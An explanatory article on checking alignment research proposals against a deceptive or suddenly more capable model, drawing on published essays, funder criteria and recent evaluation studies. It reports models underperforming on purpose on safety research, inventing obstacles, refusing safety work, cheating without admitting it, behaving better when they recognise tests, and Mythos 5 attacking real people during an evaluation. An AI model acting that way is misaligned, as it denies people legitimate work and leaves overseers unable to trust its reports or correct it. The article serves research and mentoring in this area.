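# Testing an alignment research proposal against a deceptive or suddenly more capable model

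## What the test asks and why mentors use it

The two-question test is a way to judge proposals in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more powerful. A mentor asks a junior researcher whether a planned project would still help if the model were lying, and whether it would still help if the model suddenly became far more capable.

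Suppose the junior researcher wants to make a chatbot less harmful by having people rate its answers and then training it on the ratings. Asking the lying question shows that a model that can detect when people are rating it could give good answers until the rating stops. Asking the capability question shows that, although people can rate a recipe or a short computer program, they can't usefully rate the design of a chemical plant that no human engineer understands. The project might still be worth doing, but the researcher now knows of two situations in which it would not help, and newcomers often haven't thought about either.

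### The terms

The mentor's question about "lying" concerns a deceptive model, one that behaves well when it expects people to observe or train it so that it can pursue a different aim later. The question doesn't cover the falsehoods that chatbots often state, mostly by mistake. A model can also pick up a wrong aim by accident and not try to protect it. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety* (2022), treats that as the milder problem, because developers can correct such a model once they notice.

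Definitions of scheming vary. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the word to any covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Under this definition, a model that shows isolated bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task, may not be scheming. Joe Carlsmith's stricter 2023 definition requires that the model behave well in training in order to gain power later. The mentor's question is closer to Carlsmith's definition, because the worry is that good behaviour under observation stops being evidence of anything.

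A capability jump is a large increase in a model's abilities that happens too fast for its overseers to adjust their methods. The best-known version is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In this scenario, a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not.

Iterative design is ordinary engineering practice: try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again.

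In the builder-breaker method, one side proposes a safety plan and the other looks for a case in which it fails. The two-question test gives the breaker two cases to try first.

### Wentworth's argument

The reasoning behind the test is easiest to find in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also mentors newcomers. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

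1. Iterative design works well in most technical fields. As long as people can see a problem and try again, they can probably fix it.
2. So if iterative design works for alignment, humanity probably survives advanced AI.
3. So the futures in which AI kills us are mostly futures in which iterative design fails for some reason.
4. Research lowers the risk only in futures where it changes the outcome.
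5. Therefore research should mostly aim at the cases in which iterative design fails.

Wentworth's essay doesn't state the fourth premise, though much of the argument depends on it. He spelled it out only when the researcher Richard Ngo criticized the argument in the comments. Ngo called the split between "works" and "fails" a false dichotomy, since iterative design could work more or less well, with some threshold above which humanity survives. He argued that training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, and on balance might lift the world above that threshold.

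Wentworth replied that ordinary iteration happens by default. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, companies hire testers, and developers train away the problems they find. Alignment research of the same kind would matter only if all that commercial work fell just short and a little more of it were enough. Wentworth considers that range of cases too narrow to bother with. When questioned further, he added that he thinks iterative design will almost certainly fail anyway.

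A simple calculation shows where the two of them disagree. A project's value is the sum, over each kind of future, of that future's probability multiplied by how much the project raises the chance of survival there. More trial and error adds almost nothing in futures where commercial trial and error is already enough, or where no amount would be enough, so nearly all of its value comes from the futures in between. Ngo's point was that those futures might still be the best target even if their probability were 5% instead of 50%.

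In a made-up example, a project raises survival by 20 percentage points in 5% of futures, which adds one point overall. If the hard futures make up 90% of the total, a project aimed at them has to raise survival there by a little over one point to match it. Even that might be difficult, because by assumption nobody in those futures can check their work by trying it. So the argument favours the hard cases only if researchers can make some progress on them, and nobody has measured whether they can, or how wide the band is.

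Wentworth also offered the rule of thumb that doing slightly more of what everybody already does is almost never the best use of effort. That seems like sound advice for someone choosing a topic, but it is much less clear that it is enough to justify turning down somebody else's project.

### Two causes of failure, and some others

Wentworth names two widely discussed reasons why iterative design might fail, and they are the two halves of the test.

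The test uses two scenarios. The first is fast takeoff, a sudden shift in capabilities. The first system to go through the shift has to be right on the first try, so engineers lose the "try again" step. The second is deceptive inner misalignment, in which training produces an agent inside the model that has its own aim and behaves well to fool its trainers. Engineers then lose the "see what goes wrong" step, because no test reveals a problem, however many they run.

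A commenter suggested that "irreversible catastrophe" would be a better name for the first problem than "fast takeoff", and Wentworth agreed. Iteration presumably finds a solution eventually, if one exists, but not necessarily within a fixed number of tries. The most extreme takeoff allows no tries, while a slow one with developers racing each other allows a limited number, and the problem keeps changing as the models improve. A student who expects gradual progress therefore can't dismiss a mentor's capability question by saying that jumps are unlikely, because a deadline causes much the same problem.

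Now for an awkward fact about the test. Wentworth does not think that either cause is among the most robust ways for iterative design to fail, though he does rate them among the most obviously and immediately dangerous. His essay is mostly about others:

- People can train problems out of sight, like the software executive who pays developers to cut the number of error messages on a dashboard and ends up with software that fails silently.
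- People may not know what to look for, as with a cheap garage fusion generator that works exactly as promised and that nobody thought to check for use as a bomb.
- People get what they measure: trial and error can discover what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants (Wentworth takes this one from the researcher Paul Christiano).

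None of these needs a deceptive model or a capability jump. Wentworth mentions a neural network that learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that it looked to the human observer like a successful grasp. That system was weak and had no secret plan. It was rewarded for looking right. A project could do well on both of the mentor's questions and still offer no protection against this sort of failure. A mentor who took the whole essay seriously would probably add a broader question, such as "how would you find out that this had gone wrong?"

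### How the argument has held up

Wentworth still uses the essay to challenge proposals, including a plan for building AI that accepts correction. The researcher behind that plan replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025).

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic draws a similar division between easy and hard cases in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He does not expect developers to fail if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. He sees the difficulty in two other problems, which correspond fairly well to the mentor's questions. The first is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. People who can see what is wrong in a transcript can fix the problem and try again, but they can't do this once the model's output is too complex to follow. The second is ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that the good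 behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check.

In November 2025, Hubinger thought developers had not really encountered the oversight problem yet. They had seen models behave well for bad reasons, but only in easy cases, because the misaligned models they caught tended to write out their reasoning in plain text. He expected later models to hide their reasoning better.

Hubinger wants to recover trial and error by other means. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might let developers see misalignment that the model's behaviour conceals. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, let them practise on cases where they already know the right answer. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) similarly objects that Wentworth's framing treats the worlds where iteration works as fixed, when people can make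 the real world more like them, for instance by testing very capable models in ways that everyone would survive. On this view, work that keeps iterative design going for longer is a good answer to the mentor.

Some people also defend trial and error outright. In 2025, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog argued for an approach called "Bumpers", which relies on several overlapping safeguards to catch a misaligned model so that developers can try again. The post acknowledges that using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them, and that some misaligned systems would actively try to subvert them. Its author expects that half a dozen or so safeguards could hold anyway, at least for models within a certain range of capability, but says this is not guaranteed. A student answering the two questions would have to state roughly the same caveats.

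### Why junior researchers need a question like this

A junior engineer who picks a bad project usually finds out when it breaks, but a junior alignment theorist can go for years without finding out because the systems the theory is about do not exist yet. Plenty of safety research does get feedback from experiments on current models, which *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* counts as normal science. But nobody has been able to try out a method on a system that could overpower the people testing it. The essay concludes that the community's opinions decide what counts as good work on that problem.

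That is a poor environment for learning judgment. In *Most people start with the same few bad ideas*, Wentworth guesses that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, and that about 75% of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help with alignment. These are one mentor's impressions, based on what he admits is very limited data, and commenters disputed that the ideas are bad. He recommends that people look for holes in their own plans, and suggests builder and breaker as one way to do it. MATS, a mentoring programme that pairs newcomers with senior safety researchers, lists "taste", or good judgment about research direction, as one of three things it tries to develop, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

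*How (not) to choose a research project* describes the first weeks of three people whom Wentworth mentored there. They first proposed a general method for pinning down fuzzy concepts, starting with roundness and working up to "agency" and "optimization". Wentworth told them it was the best idea he had heard so far, but they later decided it was a silly thing to work on. A coded footnote explains that he had seen only a few projects by then and the others were even worse. They took their second idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment. They didn't have a good one and went back to choosing a project, so his blunt question about the purpose of the work helped them more than Wentworth's praise had.

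### Where the test comes from

No published text seems to combine the two questions into a single rule for mentors. The closest is a list of heuristics that the same three trainees compiled, partly from what experienced researchers had told them. Its first item is to do something that helps "in the hard case", but the trainees do not say what makes a case hard. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), another list from the same programme, covers feedback, resources, excitement and whether there is a believable story in which the project reduces the risk from AI, but it includes neither of the mentor's questions.

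The two parts of the test appear in separate sources. In 2022, Hobbhahn resolved to ask how a project helps with deceptive alignment before starting it. The capability question is older. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), Scott Garrabrant wants proposals for an AI to keep working when its capabilities change, or at least to fail gracefully. One reader later called this a go-to tool for evaluating alignment proposals.

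The test combines ideas from several writings. Yudkowsky and Garrabrant were judging AI designs, which either stay safe under a capability jump or don't. Mentors apply the same thought to research, which may be a measurement, a proof or a dataset that will never be part of a powerful system. For a dataset, the mentor and student first have to agree on what it is supposed to help with.

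## Writing down what the proposal claims before testing it

Both of the mentor's questions contain the word "help", but many junior researchers haven't decided what their work would help with. A student who hasn't can answer either question with "it might, to some extent", and the mentor can't really disagree. So the reviewer first writes down, preferably with the student present, what the project will produce, who will use it, when, on which models, and what must be true of those models for the result to be of any use.

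### An invented example

In an invented proposal, a junior researcher wants to spend three months fine-tuning a chat model (training it a bit further) on questions with known answers. The model currently gives false answers to 20% of such questions, and the researcher hopes to reduce that to 5%. The proposal's only stated motivation is that honest models are safer.

This is quite a good plan because anyone can check after three months whether it worked. It is much less clear what would follow if it did. The middle column below has the student's first answers to the reviewer's questions, and the right-hand column has the answers they agree on after discussion.

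| Reviewer's question | Student's first answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will the project produce? | A more honest model | A training recipe, a question set, and error rates before and after on 1,000 questions kept out of training |
| Who will use it? | AI developers | The team at an AI company that fine-tunes chat models before release |
| When? | As soon as possible | Within about a year, each time the team trains a new model |
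| On which models? | Language models | The company's next one or two chat models |
| What must be true of those models? | (blank) | Training on questions people can check also makes the model more truthful on questions they can't check |

On 1,000 questions, the target is a drop from 200 false answers to 50. The reviewer should ask what happens to the other 150. If the model now answers them correctly, it has probably learned some facts or got better at recalling them. If it now answers "I don't know", it has learned to admit ignorance, which seems closer to what people mean by honesty. A model could also reach 5% by declining half of all the questions, including many it used to get right. So the written claim should give both the share of false answers and the share of questions the model declines.

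The 20% also doesn't separate mistakes from any lies, because the researcher doesn't know how often, if ever, the model had the right answer available in those cases but gave a different one.

### Turning the answers into an argument

Abram Demski, an alignment theorist who also mentors at MATS, offers a useful form for the written claim in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. In his account, the builder tries to construct an argument for safety with at least these properties:

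1. The argument clearly states its assumptions.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as possible, because any doubt about it is a way for the plan to fail.
3. There are as few assumptions as possible, for the same reason.
4. Each step of the reasoning is sound.
5. The conclusion is a meaningful safety guarantee.

Demski was thinking of whole plans for avoiding catastrophe, and no three-month project will guarantee safety. A reviewer can still use the same form of argument and ask for a more modest conclusion that somebody would care about.

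A meaningful conclusion usually needs more assumptions. The student in the invented example could claim only that the fine-tuned model gives false answers to 5% of questions like the ones in the test, which needs hardly any assumptions but has almost nothing to do with safety. Or the student could claim that companies using the recipe will have models that tell the truth about their own plans. That would matter a great deal, but it needs at least five assumptions: truthfulness carries over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, it carries over from general knowledge to questions about the model itself, the model doesn't treat test questions differently from real ones, the recipe works on larger models, and companies adopt it. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

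The agreed answers in the table support an intermediate claim that a company using the recipe on its next chat model will get fewer false answers to factual questions, including questions nobody checks. The student keeps the assumption about uncheckable questions and drops the claim about the model's plans. Most proposals probably have an intermediate version like this, and it's worth some effort to find it before anyone attacks the extremes.

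The student doesn't have to be certain, either. Demski points out that a builder can argue for a probabilistic conclusion, such as a 60% chance that the recipe halves the rate of false answers on the next model. But a builder who thinks a counterexample is improbable has to write that down as an assumption, where the breaker can see it. Demski also warns that one story of failure may be very unlikely, but if the breaker could obviously produce twenty more like it, together they may be too likely to dismiss.

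In a footnote, Demski suggests counting how many assumptions could fail while the conclusion remains supported, and calls this number the "safety margin". Suppose three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds, so the margin is one. A plan that rests on a single argument has a margin of zero, as nearly all proposals from junior researchers do. Demski adds that people can easily inflate the margin by accepting weak arguments, so a high margin is only weak evidence that a plan is sound.

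The "who will use it" row matters for another reason that Demski gives. The field has a list of established sub-problems, but no specific plan that fits their solutions together. Someone who picks a sub-problem from the list therefore can't be very confident that solving it contributes to anything. His advice is to spend at least a little time on the whole problem first, to get a sense of which larger plans the work might fit into. (A critic in the comments worries that this way of working throws out promising approaches too early.)

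### What "still help" means for different kinds of work

The same words mean different things for a training recipe and for a theorem. Six kinds of contribution cover most proposals.

A safeguard is a method that changes or restrains a model, such as a training recipe or a monitor that blocks dangerous actions. It still helps if it keeps preventing harm when the model works against it or is far more capable than the one its designers tested. Some funders explicitly include the hostile case in their scope. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a grant programme called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) lists two priority questions. One is how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions "even when they are attempting to carry out such actions". The other is how to design systems that don't attempt them, which is where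 a recipe for honesty would belong.

A measurement still helps if the number keeps its meaning. A measurement that has stopped working can be worse than none, because developers who read 5% when the true figure is 20% may relax. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed "construct validity" among the necessary criteria for new benchmarks in one of its calls for proposals, meaning that a test has to measure what it is supposed to measure. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists benchmarks without a credible argument for their validity among the common reasons proposals fail in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, which the grants site Granted AI reproduces. One of its examples of such an argument is "robustness under optimization pressure", which means that the score stays meaningful even when someone, or the model itself, is trying to raise it. This requirement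 is very close to the mentor's question about lying.

Evidence that a problem exists, by contrast, can be useful before any dangerous model arrives. If a researcher shows that ordinary training sometimes produces a model that lies, developers can act on the finding immediately. A well-documented case shows that the problem exists, but failing to find one shows little, because a deceptive model can hide it. How the researcher obtained the case also matters, because a sceptic can dismiss behaviour that the researcher deliberately provoked. In a funding call covering inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy pointed to research using inputs that a model could receive from someone who wasn't trying to provoke bad behaviour. Arguments that an approach will fail are useful too. An older funding call by Christiano, *AI alignment topics*, invites both newly identified failures and more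 precise arguments about which approaches won't work.

Scientific understanding is the hardest kind to specify. AISI's research agenda on *Learning Theory*, the mathematical study of how systems learn from data, names three things such work can provide: indicators that predict failure, impossibility results and new algorithm designs. The mentor's questions have different answers for each. An impossibility theorem holds for any model its assumptions cover, however capable the model is and whether or not it lies. An indicator is a measurement, and a deceptive model might learn to keep it low. A new algorithm is a safeguard, or part of one. If a student says the project is "for understanding", the reviewer can ask which of these it would lead to and what somebody would do differently after reading the result.

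A tool for other researchers, such as a dataset or software, helps only through the work people do with it. The written claim has to name at least one plausible user, and the mentor's questions then apply to that user's project. A capability jump matters mainly because it leaves less time for anyone to start using the tool.

A project that trains the person doing the work can still help if the skill carries over to later projects, and this benefit hardly depends on the model. The evidence that short programmes build the relevant skills is thin. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, participants rated their own improvement at an average of 1.35 points out of 10 in research taste and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change (the chain of steps by which a result would reduce the risk), compared with 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. Any project can be said to train the person doing it, so the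 reviewer should ask what this one teaches that a more useful one wouldn't.

Many projects belong to several kinds. In the invented example, the recipe is a safeguard, the 1,000 questions are a measurement, and the student gets practice in fine-tuning. The reviewer should write a separate claim for each and ask the student which one justifies the three months. Otherwise, if the mentor finds a flaw in the recipe, the student can say the project was really about the question set.

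### What programmes and funders ask for

Much of this information already appears in real applications. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) has the most detailed marking scheme. It gives instructions for a two-to-five-page document that participants wrote during the summer 2024 programme. Out of 100 points, 20 were for the threat model (the account of how AI might cause a catastrophe), 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for planned activities and outputs. Under theory of change, graders checked whether the plan named "any key assumptions or unknown variables" that might affect the project's impact. The invented proposal in its original form would score well on activities and outputs, where MATS wanted specific, achievable work with a timeline, but it contains almost nothing that would earn the other 60 points.

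MATS still uses this exercise, and MATS (2026) describes a research plan or project proposal as the usual first milestone. MATS decides who gets a further 6 to 12 months of funding based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. For the experimental track of its autumn 2026 programme, it wanted people who can say why their work "meaningfully reduces frontier risk, not just whether it yields a successful publication".

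It is hard to tell how much writing a plan helps. An unsigned analysis of MATS data from May 2026, *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compared reviewers' scores for the plans with mentors' later ratings of the same people. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and the correlations with later publications were close to zero. With 72 to 98 people per cohort, noise could explain much of this. Reviewers and mentors may also have been judging different things, since a project can be well executed and still do little about the risk. The analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes people think the project through, but not using its score to judge them. It can't show whether people who write plans do better work than people who don't, because everyone in the data wrote one.

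AISI gave applicants to the Alignment Project less room. The first stage allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Assessors then applied five criteria:

- "Is the proposal relevant?"
- "Is the proposal feasible?"
- "Is the proposal innovative?"
- "Is the proposal actionable?"
- "Are the team and its requested resources likely to deliver?"

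Actionable proposals had to "outline pathways for impact", including how the findings would reach the people who might apply them. This matches the "who will use it" row in the table. Nothing in the five criteria matches the last row, which covers what must be true of the models.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came in, AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The shortlisted applicants got help from AISI staff to sharpen their theory of change before the final review. At least seven in eight applicants never reached that stage, so AISI turned them down on the strength of a very short description that nobody had helped them improve. A student applying to a fund like this should work out the claim beforehand. (The Alignment Project itself has closed to applications, and UK AISI considered a similar programme unlikely in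 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants.)

Other funders ask more directly how the research relates to advanced AI. Schmidt Sciences wants "a plausible argument for why this will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". It also views applications less favorably if they don't state what would happen if the project succeeds and what people would learn if it fails. Coefficient Giving advises applicants new to the field to start with its description of the threat models their research might address.

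AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers join projects led by other participants, asks the most direct question about assumptions. In an undated template, it asks project leads what they assume about "how AGI and/or human society would work" for their theory of change to hold. AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. An applicant could answer "the model isn't trying to deceive us" or "progress stays gradual", and a reviewer would then have completed half of the two-question test. But applicants have to think of those assumptions themselves. None of these funders and programmes requires every proposal to address a deceptive model or a capability jump.

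AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI alignment project evaluation criteria* (2024), written for a course, contains a check that works for any of these forms. A project reaches the fourth level of relevance only if its write-up leaves readers confident that they could explain to someone else how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. A reviewer can try explaining this to a colleague before the meeting.

### When the mentor chooses the project

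All of this assumes that the junior researcher brings the idea. At MATS, where many such conversations probably take place, the idea often comes from the mentor. David Lindner of Google DeepMind tells applicants that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS" and offers them a list of projects. For autumn 2026, mentors from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, planned to assign projects by default but were open to pitches. In the stream run by Anthropic staff, mentors pitch projects at the start, participants have about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor.

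Other mentors leave the choice of project more open. Victoria Krakovna, also at Google DeepMind, talks through ideas with participants. Demski planned to do the same in summer 2026 and settle on a topic by the second week. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 programme gives participants wide latitude but keeps a veto to make sure the project is "both useful and viable". MATS has also let people apply with their own proposal, but warned in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this route was likely to be more selective.

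When mentors supply the list of projects, they have already screened each one with their own questions before the junior researcher arrives. Lindner's stream concentrates on risks from scheming AIs, so nearly every project there is about a deceptive model, and a newcomer could finish the programme without having to ask whether a project would still work if the model were deceptive. The newcomer also sees only the projects that the mentor kept. The mentor may never have written down the assumptions behind them, so a participant who has a week to choose between pitches could reasonably ask each mentor to fill in the right-hand column of the table.

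## Asking whether the work would help if the model were lying

Once the claim is written down, the reviewer can mark every point at which the project treats a model's words or behaviour as evidence. At each point, the reviewer asks what a deceptive model would do and whether the result would look any different from an honest model's. If it wouldn't, the project depends at that point on the model not being deceptive, and the student has to add that to the list of assumptions.

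Four kinds of deceptive behaviour are worth considering at each mark. The model might answer well only when it thinks somebody is checking, or comply during training and return to its own aim afterwards. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or give subtly bad help when the researcher uses it as an assistant.

### Marking up the invented proposal

The invented honesty project, which fine-tunes a chat model to cut its false answers from 20% to 5%, has at least five such points.

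| Where the project relies on a model | What a deceptive model might do | Would the result look different? |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% error rate before training | Get answers wrong on purpose | No, it looks like ignorance |
| Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | Comply for as long as the training lasts | No, the error rate falls as planned |
| The 5% error rate on the 1,000 held-out questions | Answer well because the questions look like a test | No |
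| Replies of "I don't know" | Say this when it does know | Only if the researcher has other evidence that it knows |
| Scoring code that an AI assistant helped to write | Give subtly bad help | Only if somebody checks the code or rescores some answers by hand |

The student could easily miss the last row, because the proposal never mentions an assistant. But many people now use a model to help write research code, and so do the big developers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the software that evaluated them. The assistant may well be a different model from the one under study, in which case the reviewer has to ask about both.

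The project could still be useful despite the three flat "no" answers. A deceptive model has little reason to mislead a customer about the boiling point of ethanol, so the recipe might well keep its everyday benefit. But the student loses the claim about questions nobody checks, at least where the model could gain from a false answer. The only evidence for that claim is the score on questions people did check, and a deceptive model would answer those truthfully.

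Some steps that rely on a model's output are safe even if the model is lying. For example, if a model writes a mathematical proof and a researcher runs it through a proof checker, an invalid proof would fail whatever the model's aims were. The researcher still has to make sure the theorem in the file is the one they wanted, but they don't have to trust the model about the proof.

### What a pass is worth

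Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a good score should reassure anyone. Write D for "the model is deceptive" and H for "the model is honest". Then:

P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) × P(D) / [P(pass | D) × P(D) + P(pass | H) × P(H)]

Suppose the student initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chat model is deceptive. (The whole example is made up.) The model passes if, after fine-tuning, it gives false answers to no more than 50 of the 1,000 held-out questions. Suppose also that 95% of honest models would pass, and that 95% of deceptive models would too, because they can tell they are being tested.

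Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be deceptive, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 honest models, 855 would pass. Deceptive models would therefore account for 95 of the 950 passes, or 10%, which is the same figure the student had before doing three months of work.

If a better test lets only half of the deceptive models pass, there are 50 deceptive passes and still 855 honest ones. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is deceptive to 50/905, or about 5.5%.

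| Honest models that pass | Deceptive models that pass | Probability of deception after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 99% | 10.4% | 2% |

For a given starting probability, the size of the change depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. The bottom row is unusual but possible. A deceptive model is trying to pass, while an honest one may not be trying especially hard, so deceptive models could pass slightly more often. A good score would then very slightly raise the probability that the model is deceptive.

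More questions of the same kind don't help much. If the student had two of the better tests and they were independent, a model that passed both would have about a 3% chance of being deceptive. But a deceptive model that recognises the first test will probably recognise a second one like it. If the same half of deceptive models pass both tests, the chance stays between 5% and 6%.

The 50% is the hard number to estimate. Nobody has a supply of models that became deceptive on their own, so the student has to guess unless researchers deliberately build models that lie and run the test on those. Still, it's often clear what would lower the number. In the honesty project, the student could place the questions in the middle of ordinary-looking work and choose ones whose answers the researcher can check but the model has no particular reason to think anyone can.

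AISI has tried something similar for a different worry, that a model might sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the Claude models often refused to do the work. They also checked whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use, and none could do so reliably. This makes the finding stronger evidence than it would be if the models could easily tell they were being tested.

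AISI's second round of these tests, which checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way, was harder to interpret. Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, but AISI advises caution in interpreting the results, partly because models are getting better at noticing tests. A zero from a model that has noticed the test belongs nearer the top row of the table than the middle one.

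Failures are usually more informative than passes, even when the model has an excuse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

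### How often models suspect a test

The top row of the table is plausible only if models can tell a test from real use. They often can now, and researchers have seen this affect results for more than a year.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a training method meant to stop models acting covertly, for instance by lying or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. These results are less convincing if the models might be lying, because they often speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the training made such speculation more explicit. Covert actions rose when the researchers edited this suspicion out of the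 reasoning and fell when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models believing they were being tested, and it was unclear how much would remain in ordinary use.

Anthropic ran into the same trouble a few weeks later. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the company's alignment tests and would then "generally behave unusually well", according to the company's report, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*.

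Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations. They showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts of both kinds and asked several questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that its answers rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three big American families. Because the models were asked to judge each transcript, the study doesn't measure how often they wonder about tests unprompted.

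Other evidence suggests that models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of AISI's test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Developers don't have to train for this. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during ordinary capability training in o3 and later models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

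A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a project only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is patchier. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how the awareness changed those choices, or even whether it made the behaviour look better or worse. The complaint is fair, because without that information a reader can't fill in the second column of the Bayes table.

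A model that suspects a test may still behave worse than it does in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study of six models that compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real programming sessions. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

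The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as part of an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. But a student can't just assume that the real figure is worse than the measured one, because it could be better.

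The same study also gives some reason to keep using tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use too, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. The company adds that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A student who builds a convincing test this year should probably check it again on the next model.

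One tempting shortcut is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests and, if there are none, trust the result. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, give good reason not to. In six models with publicly available weights, they found an internal signal that separated test questions from ordinary conversation. They then compared it with what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of test awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and the written remarks never rose above 0.19. A model can carry the information without mentioning it. (They also note that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often. So plenty of remarks are a problem, and a lack of remarks settles nothing.)

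None of this shows that current models are deceptive in the sense the mentor has in mind. A deceptive model has to be able to recognise a test, but an honest model can recognise one too, and might say so. Recent evidence suggests that a model could realistically have the opportunity to deceive, but it is much less informative about whether any model has a hidden long-term aim.

Sometimes the motive hardly matters, though. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities work. It completed about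 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, according to the OpenAI post quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly.

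Williams may well be right, but a student who relied on that model would have had the same bad results either way. Asking the model might not have helped. When AISI tested models for cheating (completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means), every model tried it, and they didn't reliably admit it afterwards. So even a reviewer who thinks scheming models are years away has reason to answer the last row of the honesty project's table properly.

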